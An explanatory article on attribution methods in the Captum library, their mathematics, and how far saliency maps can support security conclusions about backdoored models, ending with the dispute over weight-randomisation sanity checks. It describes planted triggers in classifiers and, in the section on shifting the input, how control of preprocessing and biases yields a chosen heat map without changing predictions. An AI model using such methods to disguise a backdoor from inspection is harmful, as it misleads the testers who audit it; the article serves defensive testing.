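# Attribution tools such as Captum in the security testing of AI models, and what they can and cannot show

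## How attribution methods work and what Captum contains

Attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input, or each unit inside the model, contributed to it. For an image classifier, the parts of the input are pixels, and the scores form a heat map over the picture, called a saliency map. For a language model, the parts are words or fragments of words. Researchers developed most of these methods in the 2010s to debug neural networks, whose millions of numerical weights nobody can read like ordinary program code. Captum, an open-source library from Facebook (now Meta), puts many of these methods behind one programming interface, so that running one takes a few lines of code.

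Security testers have adopted these tools because many attacks on AI models use a part of the input that should not matter, such as a sticker on a road sign, a few bytes at the end of a malicious program, or a sentence hidden in a web page that a chatbot reads. A heat map that is brightest over the sticker suggests that the sticker influenced the model's output, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the method computed, and the methods compute quite different things.

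### Scores from gradients

We can write the model as a function $F$ that turns an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ into a number. A classifier produces one number per class, so the tester picks a class, say "stop sign", and uses that class's score as $F(x)$. An attribution is a list of numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, where $\phi_i$ is the credit given to $x_i$, though this leaves "credit" undefined.

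Gradient-based methods take it from derivatives. The plain gradient is

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

the rate at which the score changes when $x_i$ alone moves a little. Saliency maps often show its absolute value. Gradient times input multiplies by the feature's own value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The idea of multiplying the gradient by the input comes from linear models. If $F(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$, the gradient with respect to $x_i$ is the weight $w_i$, and the product $w_ix_i$ is exactly what feature $i$ adds to $F(x)$.

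Neural networks are not linear, so the gradient at $x$ describes the network's behavior only close to $x$. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with a network of one variable, $F(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The output rises with slope 1 from $F(0) = 0$ to $F(1) = 1$, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though $x$ is the only input and raising it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

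Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, needs a baseline $x'$: a reference input, such as a black image, that stands for the absence of the features. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

In the example, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1.

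That the score equals the whole rise in output is no accident. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output at a point along the line. By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha)$ is the sum over all features of $(x_i - x_i')\,\partial F/\partial x_i$. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0)$ on one side and the sum of the scores on the other, so

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

This property is called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, and completeness provides a way to check that approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 percent of the value completeness requires, although their translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Captum can return the remaining gap, called the "convergence delta", along with the scores.

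A small gap does not show that the scores are divided correctly among the features, because completeness constrains only their total. A procedure that assigned the entire difference to one randomly chosen pixel would also satisfy it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field's mathematics, makes the related point that integrating along any smooth path from baseline to input gives the same total but can divide it differently among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line on grounds of symmetry. It is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features that are interchangeable in the function and have equal values in both input and baseline.

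The baseline matters at least as much as the path. Take $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the point $(1, 1)$, an example from Sarpong and Commey. With baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives each feature one half. With baseline $(1, 0)$, it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs from its baseline value. Both answers are valid because they explain different changes. The factor $x_i - x_i'$ is zero wherever input and baseline agree, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores zero, even if the network relies on it. A black sticker that flips the prediction would therefore score zero, and a tester who had not considered the baseline could miss it. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and on which the model's score is near zero. For text, they replace each word's numerical representation with a vector of zeros.

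Grad-CAM is coarser and works inside the network. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, passes the picture through layers of "feature maps", grids that record where some visual pattern occurs. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th map in a chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one, and $Z$ the number of positions in its grid. Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over each map and then uses the averages as weights:

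$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad L_{uv} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{uv}\Big).$$

Software then stretches the grid $L$ to the size of the picture. In ResNet-50, a common image network, the last grid has 7 by 7 positions for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers a block 32 pixels wide. Cells of this size work well enough for locating a dog but poorly for outlining a sticker ten pixels across.

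Several other gradient-based methods are variations on these. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting maps, which removes much of the speckle. Gradient SHAP averages the Integrated Gradients calculation over many randomly drawn baselines. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) pass credit backwards through the network layer by layer under rules that preserve the total. DeepLIFT does this by comparing each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution let only non-negative gradients pass backwards through certain units. Guided backpropagation's maps look crisp, but they barely change when a tester replaces the network's weights with random ones.

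### Scores from removing parts of the input

Perturbation-based methods need no derivatives. They alter part of the input and measure what happens to the output, so they also work on a model that the tester can query but not open. Feature ablation replaces one feature, or one group of features, with its baseline value:

$$\phi_i = F(x) - F(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x_i').$$

Occlusion does the same with a rectangular patch that slides across an image. Where patches overlap, Captum gives each pixel the average difference across all the patches that covered it.

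Removing one feature at a time can miss evidence that appears twice in the input. Let $F(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, with input $(1, 1)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$. The output is 1, and it stays 1 if either feature alone is replaced with 0, because the other is still 1. Ablation therefore gives both features a score of 0, even though replacing both lowers the output to 0. If a model responds to two identical stickers in this way, a tester who covers them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither affects the output.

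Shapley values deal with this by trying each feature in all possible company. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features, and for any subset $S$ let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the features in $S$ keep their values and the rest take baseline values. Then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

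The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in the output when that feature is switched on, taken over all orders of switching the features on one by one from the baseline. For the maximum, there are two orders. In each, the first feature raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each feature has a Shapley value of one half. The two values add up to the full difference in output because Shapley values satisfy completeness.

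On the same example, the Integrated Gradients result depends on how the software breaks a tie, because the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ runs along $x_1 = x_2$, where the maximum has no unique derivative. A network that computes the maximum as $x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, with the usual convention that the slope of $\max(0, t)$ at $t = 0$ is 0, gives all the credit to $x_2$. If the two variables are swapped in that formula, all the credit goes to $x_1$, although the function is the same. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can also differ when the path does not run along such a line. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, Sundararajan and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients credits only $x_1$, the smaller value, while Shapley values again give one half each. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

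Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation, because it requires the model's output for all $2^d$ subsets of $d$ features, which is more than a million subsets for 20 features. Implementations therefore sample a limited number of feature orders, or group pixels into regions and treat each region as one feature. They also differ in how they represent an absent feature. One can substitute a fixed or randomly drawn value, or average over the values the feature tends to take given the features that remain. Sarpong and Commey point out that these two approaches give the same result only when the features are statistically independent, which real features seldom are.

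LIME fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of $x$. It draws many masks $z$, strings of ones and zeros that say which features to keep, runs the model on each masked input $x_z$, and looks for the simple function $g$ (normally linear, with few terms) that best reproduces the outputs:

$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(F(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to masked inputs that resemble $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated choices of $g$. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. KernelSHAP is the same regression without the penalty, using the weighting $\pi(z) = (d-1) / \big[\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)\big]$, where $|z|$ is the number of features kept. With this weighting and completeness as a constraint, the coefficients are the Shapley values. Other weightings generally give different scores for the same model and masks.

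| Method | What the tester needs | Runs of the model per input | Scores sum to $F(x) - F(x')$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Access to gradients | One, forward and back | No |
| Gradient times input | Access to gradients | One, forward and back | For linear models with a zero baseline, not in general |
| Integrated Gradients | Access to gradients, a baseline | One per step, often 20 to 300 | Yes |
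| Grad-CAM | Access to a convolutional layer and its gradients | One, forward and back | No |
| Occlusion, feature ablation | Outputs, a replacement value | One per patch or feature | Not in general |
| Shapley values | Outputs, a baseline | $2^d$ for an exact answer, fewer with sampling | Yes |
| LIME | Outputs, a replacement value | One per sampled mask | Not in general |

### What Captum contains

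Captum works with models in PyTorch, the most widely used framework for neural-network research. In *Captum*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) describe three groups of methods. Input attribution, which they call primary attribution, scores each input feature by its effect on the output. Layer attribution scores each unit in a hidden layer by its effect on the output. Neuron attribution scores each input feature by its effect on one hidden unit.

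Most methods exist in all three forms with small changes. Captum's *API Reference* lists sixteen for inputs alone, among them every method in the table above except Grad-CAM, which appears there as a layer method. A typical layer method is conductance, which follows the credit from Integrated Gradients as it flows through a hidden unit $h$:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_h(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha,$$

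with the derivatives taken along the same straight line. Summed over a whole layer, conductance again gives $F(x) - F(x')$. A tester could use it to ask which units carry the effect of a suspicious patch, and then switch those units off.

Users choose the baseline themselves. Kokhlikyan and colleagues mention black images, white images and the average of the two as common choices for pictures, and warn that the quality of Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, the SHAP variants, ablation and occlusion depends on the choice. The shared interface makes it easy to compare methods and baselines, but also to keep swapping them until a map looks convincing.

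Captum's *Introduction* lists model developers and interpretability researchers as the library's main audience, and security was not its original purpose. Version 0.1 contained only gradient-based methods, according to the release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*. Version 0.2 added ablation, occlusion, Grad-CAM and sampled Shapley values, and version 0.3 added LIME, KernelSHAP and two measures of explanation quality.

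In version 0.4, the developers added tools that Meta AI (2021) presented as a way to uncover a model's vulnerabilities. Two are standard adversarial attacks, which look for small input changes that make the model err. The fast gradient sign method shifts every input value up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the model's error. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and pulls the result back whenever it moves too far from the original input. An "attack comparator" measures how much different attacks or distortions degrade the same model's performance. The minimal-perturbation tool searches for the smallest change of a chosen type, such as the least amount of blur, that makes the model misclassify an input. These tools provide evidence that a heat map lacks, because they change the input and record the effect, but none of them explains a prediction.

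The same release included TCAV, which tests how sensitive a model is to a concept, such as stripes or positive adjectives, that the user defines through examples. Version 0.5 added TracIn, which estimates how much a given training example affected a given prediction.

Version 0.7, which *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) introduced, extended attribution to prompts. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or fragment) at a time, so the score to explain is usually the log-probability of a whole answer $y$ given the prompt $x$:

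$$F(x) = \log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The user decides what counts as a feature. One example in the release notes uses a prompt template about a man named Dave who lives in Palm Coast, Florida, and works as a lawyer, and the model has to continue with his interests. The features are the name, city, state, job and pronoun, and each has its own baseline, such as "Sarah" for "Dave" and "doctor" for "lawyer". Five features make only 32 combinations, so even exact Shapley values are practical to compute. The baselines affect the result as much as they do for images. A score for "lawyer" against "doctor" measures how the answer depends on that swap, and would be different against "thief" or an empty string. According to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, ablation, Shapley values, LIME and KernelSHAP all work this way, though LIME and KernelSHAP cannot score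 each output token separately. Testers who have the model's weights can also use gradient-based prompt attribution.

Version 0.8 added influence functions, a second and older approach to training data. For a training example $a$ and a test example $b$, the score is

$$\nabla_\theta L(a)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(b),$$

where $L$ is the loss (the model's error on an example), $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. It approximates how the loss on $b$ would change if one gave $a$ slightly less weight and retrained the model to its optimum. For security the attraction is plain: if an attacker slipped altered examples into the training set, a misclassified input might lead back to them. The tester needs the training data, however, and someone who receives a finished model from a supplier often has none.

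According to Captum's package page, the library is at version 0.9.0 in 2026, which requires Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 or later. The developers have retired Captum Insights, the interactive viewer that came with early versions.

Computing time rarely rules these methods out for a single input. Kokhlikyan and colleagues timed two of them on VGG19, an image network from 2014, using one picture of 224 by 224 pixels. On one GPU, Integrated Gradients with 2,990 steps took 41.62 seconds and feature ablation took 140.4 seconds. On eight GPUs, they took 15.06 and 22.02 seconds. Integrated Gradients usually uses at most about a tenth as many steps, so a routine run should take a few seconds. Computing time is a bigger obstacle when scanning tens of thousands of images, or when using ablation on a model with billions of weights, because ablation needs a separate run for every feature.

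Captum is one of several attribution libraries. The methods SHAP and LIME each have a Python package of the same name, and both packages work with models from any framework. The SHAP package includes TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for ensembles of decision trees in polynomial time, so it is the natural choice for the many malware detectors of that type. Kokhlikyan and colleagues name DeepExplain, Alibi and InterpretML as earlier libraries with the same aim as Captum but too little support for PyTorch. Quantus and Xplique are better than Captum for checking explanations. Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* lists six categories of tests: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and axiomatic. Xplique, whose measures appear in DEEL-AI's *API*, has a built-in test of whether an attribution map changes when one randomises the model's weights.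 Captum's own metrics module has only two measures, and these can miss flaws in an explanation.

### Captum's two quality measures

The property that matters most in an explanation is faithfulness, the degree to which the scores match what the model actually uses. Nobody has a table of true scores to compare against, so researchers test predictions that follow from the scores. Captum's two measures come from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (in)fidelity and sensitivity of explanations*. Write $\Phi(F, x)$ for the whole list of scores and let $I$ be a random change to the input. Infidelity is

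$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, F, x) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi(F,x) - (F(x) - F(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term, $I^{\top}\Phi$, is the drop in output that the scores predict when $I$ is subtracted from the input. The second term is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between them, and lower is better.

Infidelity depends on which input changes are averaged over. Consider again $F(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ at $x = 2$. If the only change is the full step to the baseline, $I = 2$, the output drops by 1. The gradient is 0, so it predicts no drop and has infidelity 1. Integrated Gradients in its per-unit form, without the factor $x - x'$, is 0.5, so it predicts a drop of exactly 1 and has infidelity 0. If $I$ is instead 0.5, the output does not change, so the gradient has infidelity 0 and Integrated Gradients has infidelity 0.0625. The ranking reverses even though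 the model and the attribution maps are the same. Captum leaves the choice of $I$ to the user, so an infidelity figure needs to be reported with a description of the changes used.

Yeh and colleagues also tested infidelity with people. They trained two classifiers on pictures that showed a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other; one classifier relied on the image and the other on the caption. Sixteen participants looked at heat maps and guessed which half the model was using. They were right 47 percent of the time with gradient maps and 53 percent with Integrated Gradients, both close to chance. With maps built to minimise infidelity, they were right 88 percent of the time. The sample is small, at 32 guesses per method, and the best maps had an advantage because the researchers had defined the changes $I$ as removing one half or the other. An investigator who already suspects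 the right region gets a much better map than one who doesn't know where to look.

The other measure, maximum sensitivity, concerns stability. It records how far the map moves when the input moves by at most a small radius $r$. In Captum's version, which divides by the size of the original map,

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi, F, x, r) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \frac{\|\Phi(F, y) - \Phi(F, x)\|}{\|\Phi(F, x)\|}.$$

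Lower is again better. An "explanation" that ignores both model and input and always returns the same map $c$, such as a bright blob in the middle of the frame, gets the best possible score. For every $y$ the numerator is $\|c - c\| = 0$, so the maximum is 0. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge this and call the optimum a "vacuous constant explanation". Infidelity does penalize such a map. For a linear model with weights $w$, the gap inside the square is $I^{\top}(c - w)$, and its average square over changes in all directions is zero only if $c$ equals $w$. Stability is therefore worth having only in a map that has already shown some connection to the model.

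The software also only estimates the maximum. According to Captum's *Metrics*, it draws ten random points within a radius of 0.02 by default and reports the largest change among them; Quantus draws 200. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so ten random points cover very little of the space around it. The result is a lower bound on the true maximum, and an attacker who searches for the worst direction may find a much larger change than random sampling does.

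### What a security tester might conclude

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that a particular input pattern, called the trigger, sets off. A sign classifier with a backdoor might read signs correctly unless they carry a small yellow square, and report any sign with the square as a speed limit. A shortcut, or spurious feature, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task. Sundararajan and colleagues found a shortcut that nobody had planted when they applied Integrated Gradients to a model that sorts questions by type: it treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an internal activation to test whether it changes the output, such as replacing "charles" with another name and running the model again.

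A tester might want to draw four different conclusions from a heat map. The most modest is that particular pixels in this picture caused this output. Attribution methods address that question directly, but the map is a hypothesis until someone covers those pixels, preferably with more than one kind of fill, and sees the output change. Experiments on networks with known triggers can measure how often the map highlights the right place.

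A single attribution map can suggest that a model has a certain weakness, such as misreading almost any sign with a yellow square on it, but supporting that conclusion requires tests on many inputs. Testers can paste the square onto many signs that the model had read correctly, count how many it now gets wrong, and compare the result with a control, such as a square of another colour.

Attribution scores alone cannot show that someone tampered with a model, because they contain no information about how the model came to behave as it does. A network may react to a yellow square because an attacker trained it to, or because most of the speed-limit signs in its training set happened to carry one, and the scores may look the same. To tell the two apart, a tester also needs the training data, a trustworthy copy of the model, or a large collection of clean and backdoored models for comparison.

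The hardest conclusion to support is that a model is free of a weakness. Suppose a clean model and a backdoored one give identical outputs on every input without the trigger, and the tester's inputs, including the altered copies and intermediate points that the methods generate, never come near the trigger. Then the input gradients, ablation scores and Shapley values are the same for both models, and so are any heat maps built from them. Methods that depend on the network's internals, such as Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and LRP, may still give different maps, but the difference need not indicate a backdoor. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and LRP can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. Real backdoored models rarely match clean ones this closely, and planting a backdoor may change how a model treats ordinary inputs. But clean-looking maps are evidence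 of safety only to the extent that the tester has reason to expect such changes and to think the method would have shown them.

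## Testing whether a saliency map depends on the model

If a saliency map highlights an unexpected part of a picture, the model may be relying on something odd, or the attribution method may be wrong. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, point out that people cannot confidently tell these two cases apart by looking. A sensible-looking map is no more reliable, since a faulty method can produce one even for a faulty model. A tester can catch some faulty methods by changing the model drastically and checking whether the map changes too. If the map stays the same, it cannot have shown much about what the model had learned.

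### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests. In the first, they computed maps for a trained network, replaced its weights with random numbers, computed maps for the same images again and measured how similar the two sets were. They randomised the weights in a cascade, starting at the layer nearest the output and working down until no trained weights were left. They also randomised single layers while leaving the rest as trained.

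"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and randomised its weights in 17 steps. It also used a small convolutional network and a multi-layer perceptron, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. Both were trained on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, which shows clothes in the same format.

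They compared maps with four measures. The first two are Spearman rank correlations, one computed with signed scores and the other with absolute values. This correlation is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch. The fourth correlates histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each map. To calibrate the measures, they compared real maps for 50 ImageNet pictures with random noise, and all four measures were within 0.005 of zero.

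The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's, failed because their maps hardly changed, whichever layers the researchers randomised. For an Inception v4 network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation also produced virtually the same map with trained weights as with completely random ones.

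Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline remained visible after the weights in several blocks were randomized, and the absolute scores stayed highly correlated with the original ones. The correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The maps still highlighted roughly the same pixels, but whether those pixels counted for or against the class had become arbitrary.

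In the second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a network until it gave the assigned label for more than 95 percent of its training pictures. A network can do this only by memorising, and it does no better than chance on new pictures. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps changed sign in many places but kept the digit's shape, so an analyst could easily have mistaken them for legitimate maps. This test is closer to a security tester's problem than the first, because a backdoored network is also a trained network that has learned the wrong relation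 between pictures and labels.

### Why an edge detector can look like an explanation

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness, using no model and no training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for Inception v3 and found the two strikingly similar, most of all for guided backpropagation and its variants. Because edges trace an object's outline, a viewer who knows that the network answered "junco" will readily accept the junco's outline as the reason for that answer.

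Convolution itself produces part of this effect. Take one row of pixels with brightness 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5, continuing the same way on both sides, and a network with a single untrained filter. At each pixel the filter computes three times the pixel's brightness minus the brightness of its two neighbours. The network sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The filter gives 1, 1, 1, −3, 9, 5, 5, 5, so it is switched off only at the fourth pixel, on the dark side of the edge. Since a switched-off position passes no gradient, the gradients of the total with respect to the eight pixels are

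$$1,\ 1,\ 2,\ -2,\ 2,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1.$$

The map is flat everywhere except at the edge, even though the filter is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues derived that, in two dimensions, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which filter positions around it are active. That pattern is uniform in flat regions and irregular at edges. They suggest, but do not prove, that something similar happens in deeper networks.

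A saliency map can also show familiar shapes because the method multiplies by the input. If $x$ is a white digit on black and $u$ is a vector of random numbers, their elementwise product is zero on the background and noisy on the digit, so it looks like the digit. Experiments on backdoored networks, where the correct attribution is known, have since compared attribution methods with edge detectors.

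### Shifting the input

In the weight test, the model changes and the map should change with it. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) had already tested the reverse by changing something that does not affect the model's predictions and checking whether the map stayed the same.

A network with one input, weight 2 and bias 0 gives the output 2 for the input 1. If someone changes the encoding of the data by adding 3 to every input, and sets the bias to −6 to compensate, the input becomes 4 and the output is still $2 \times 4 - 6 = 2$. The gradient is also still 2, but gradient times input rises from $2 \times 1 = 2$ to $2 \times 4 = 8$.

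Integrated Gradients with baseline 0 also goes from 2 to 8. It still satisfies completeness, because the second network's output at 0 is −6 and $2 - (-6) = 8$. The trouble is that 0 in the new encoding corresponds to −3 in the old one, so the method is measuring from a different starting point. Moving the baseline by the same 3 repairs it:

$$(4 - 3) \times 2 = 2.$$

Kindermans and colleagues ran the experiment on an MNIST network with 98.3 percent accuracy, shifting the pixel values from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0. The gradient and guided backpropagation maps stayed identical. The maps from gradient times input changed, as did those from Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros. The Integrated Gradients maps did not change when the baseline was a black image, meaning one filled with the lowest pixel value in the data, because the shift moved that baseline too.

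Using the lowest pixel value as the baseline corrects only for a uniform shift. When the researchers added a checkerboard pattern to every image and adjusted the model's biases to compensate, the lowest pixel value no longer represented black everywhere, and the checkerboard appeared in the heat map. Adding the same checkerboard to the baseline would cancel it, but a tester would have to know it was there.

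They also chose a map in advance, a hand-drawn cat, and calculated the input shift that would produce it. If $g$ is the gradient and $s$ the desired score, gradient times input gives $s$ when the shift is $m = s/g - x$. In the small example, a score of 100 needs a shift of 49 and a bias of −98, and the output is still 2. Someone who controls both the preprocessing and the first layer's biases can therefore produce a chosen map for a particular input without changing any predictions. A tester should inspect the preprocessing code and choose the baseline in the units the network receives.

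Guided backpropagation gets through this test easily and fails the weight test. Passing one check says little about the other.

### The dispute over the randomisation test

Critics accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they disagree with Adebayo and colleagues about what a high or low similarity shows.

An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and two co-authors, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), reported that random networks give much the same maps as trained ones. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) attributed the result for Integrated Gradients to the way the maps were compared. Nearly 80 percent of the pixels in a typical MNIST picture are black. With a black baseline, these pixels all score exactly zero whatever the network, and the shared zeros push the rank correlation of absolute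 scores towards 1. Two random positive vectors that share zeros in only half their positions already correlate above 0.8.

When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation between attributions from trained and random networks dropped to 0. When they used absolute values on only the non-black pixels, it levelled off at about 0.4. Two vectors made by multiplying the same picture by unrelated random numbers correlate at 0.424, so the remaining correlation came from the picture itself. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which replaced the workshop paper, reports both kinds of correlation. Sundararajan and Taly's reply shows that the values Integrated Gradients produces depend on the model, but many heat maps display absolute values, so viewers see only the part that survives randomisation.

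In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that a method can fail a sanity check because of the choice of task. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so the maps for a random network and a trained one may both highlight the digit, and for the trained network that may be correct. They built tasks where the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this test, because it highlighted only the photograph that determined the label on the trained network but highlighted both on a random one.

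Yona and Greenfeld show example maps but give no similarity scores, so their evidence is weaker than the evidence they are responding to. It is still enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model altogether. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) also concludes that a failure should be attributed to a particular combination of method, network and task. The X-ray example still stands, however, and a tester can rarely redesign the task.

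The most damaging objections come from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They begin with SSIM, which for two patches $A$ and $B$ contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. Unrelated noise has zero covariance, which makes the factor nearly zero. A "method" that returned fresh random noise every time would thus pass with almost the best possible score. Gradients in deep networks are themselves noisy, and this may account for some of their success in the test.

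Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network intact. If the untouched lower layers do not respond to a patch of plain grass, no set of weights above them can make the grass matter, so a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but those in one group are ten times as large, and under random weights that group adds something positive to a neuron. By a theorem of Binder and colleagues, the group of smaller activations then has at most about a 3 percent chance of contributing as much or more. Some networks, such as ResNet-34, also have skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer unchanged. After the researchers randomised one such layer, the class scores still correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar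 too.

Randomising layers from the bottom up destroys the strong activations first, which avoids some of this problem. Quantus can randomise layers from the top down, from the bottom up, or independently, and *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) used all three methods. Its maps lost their structure after the first layer was randomised, whether the test started at the top or the bottom.

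Binder and colleagues also compared the weight test with an occlusion test. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each picture with blurred copies and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP found more influential regions than the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients did, which nearly reverses the ranking from the weight test. The two results are compatible because the object in an ordinary photograph often has the strongest edges, so a map that follows edges will find regions that matter even if it reflects little of what the network learned. A faint or blurry trigger can affect the prediction without having strong edges, so a good occlusion score on ordinary pictures should not reassure a security tester much.

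Binder and colleagues conclude that the weight test can show whether randomising the weights affects a map at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. This conclusion seems right.

### The test in 2026

Researchers still run the test on new methods, and some still fail it. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, rewrite a network as the difference between two networks with non-negative weights, then compute attributions on the pair. One of their methods, SplitLRP, applies layer-wise relevance propagation to the pair. They randomised the last three layers of VGG16, an image network, and compared the maps before and after. They ran the gradient, Integrated Gradients and deconvolution with Captum's default settings.

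| Method | HOG | Spearman | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |
| Deconvolution | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| SplitLRP (four versions) | 0.994 to 0.998 | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.446 to 0.562 |

SplitLRP's maps barely changed as measured by HOG and Spearman, although the layers that turn visual features into a class had been randomized. Zimmermann and Loho attribute this to values growing so large in networks without negative weights that changes in the last layers have little effect. A tester who reported only SSIM would reach the opposite conclusion, because Integrated Gradients looks like the least sensitive method in the table by that measure.

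SplitLRP still does well at pointing to objects. The brightest pixel in the maps from its best version fell inside the object in 87.1 percent of pictures, compared with 79.7 percent for Integrated Gradients and 45.8 percent for a random map. But SplitLRP would be a poor choice for investigating an attack that altered only the last layers.

*Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues' criticism. It also reports that LIME and KernelSHAP passed the test for an unusual reason. A fully randomised ResNet-50 no longer responded when they switched image regions on and off, so both returned a constant map, which by convention counts as similarity 0. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports maps that resemble edge detection but change a great deal when all the weights are randomised. Over 100 ImageNet pictures, the correlation between old and new maps was 0.278,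 and the regions they selected overlapped by only 4.2 percent of their combined area. A map that resembles edge detection is therefore worth testing, but the resemblance alone does not show that it would fail.

Sarpong and Commey include randomisation tests in a ten-item reporting checklist for attribution studies. They say a study should report the result of at least one such test, the baseline, and whether the map shows signed or absolute scores. They call the tests necessary but not sufficient. But their table lists Integrated Gradients as passing, without noting that Adebayo and colleagues found a difference between signed and absolute scores.

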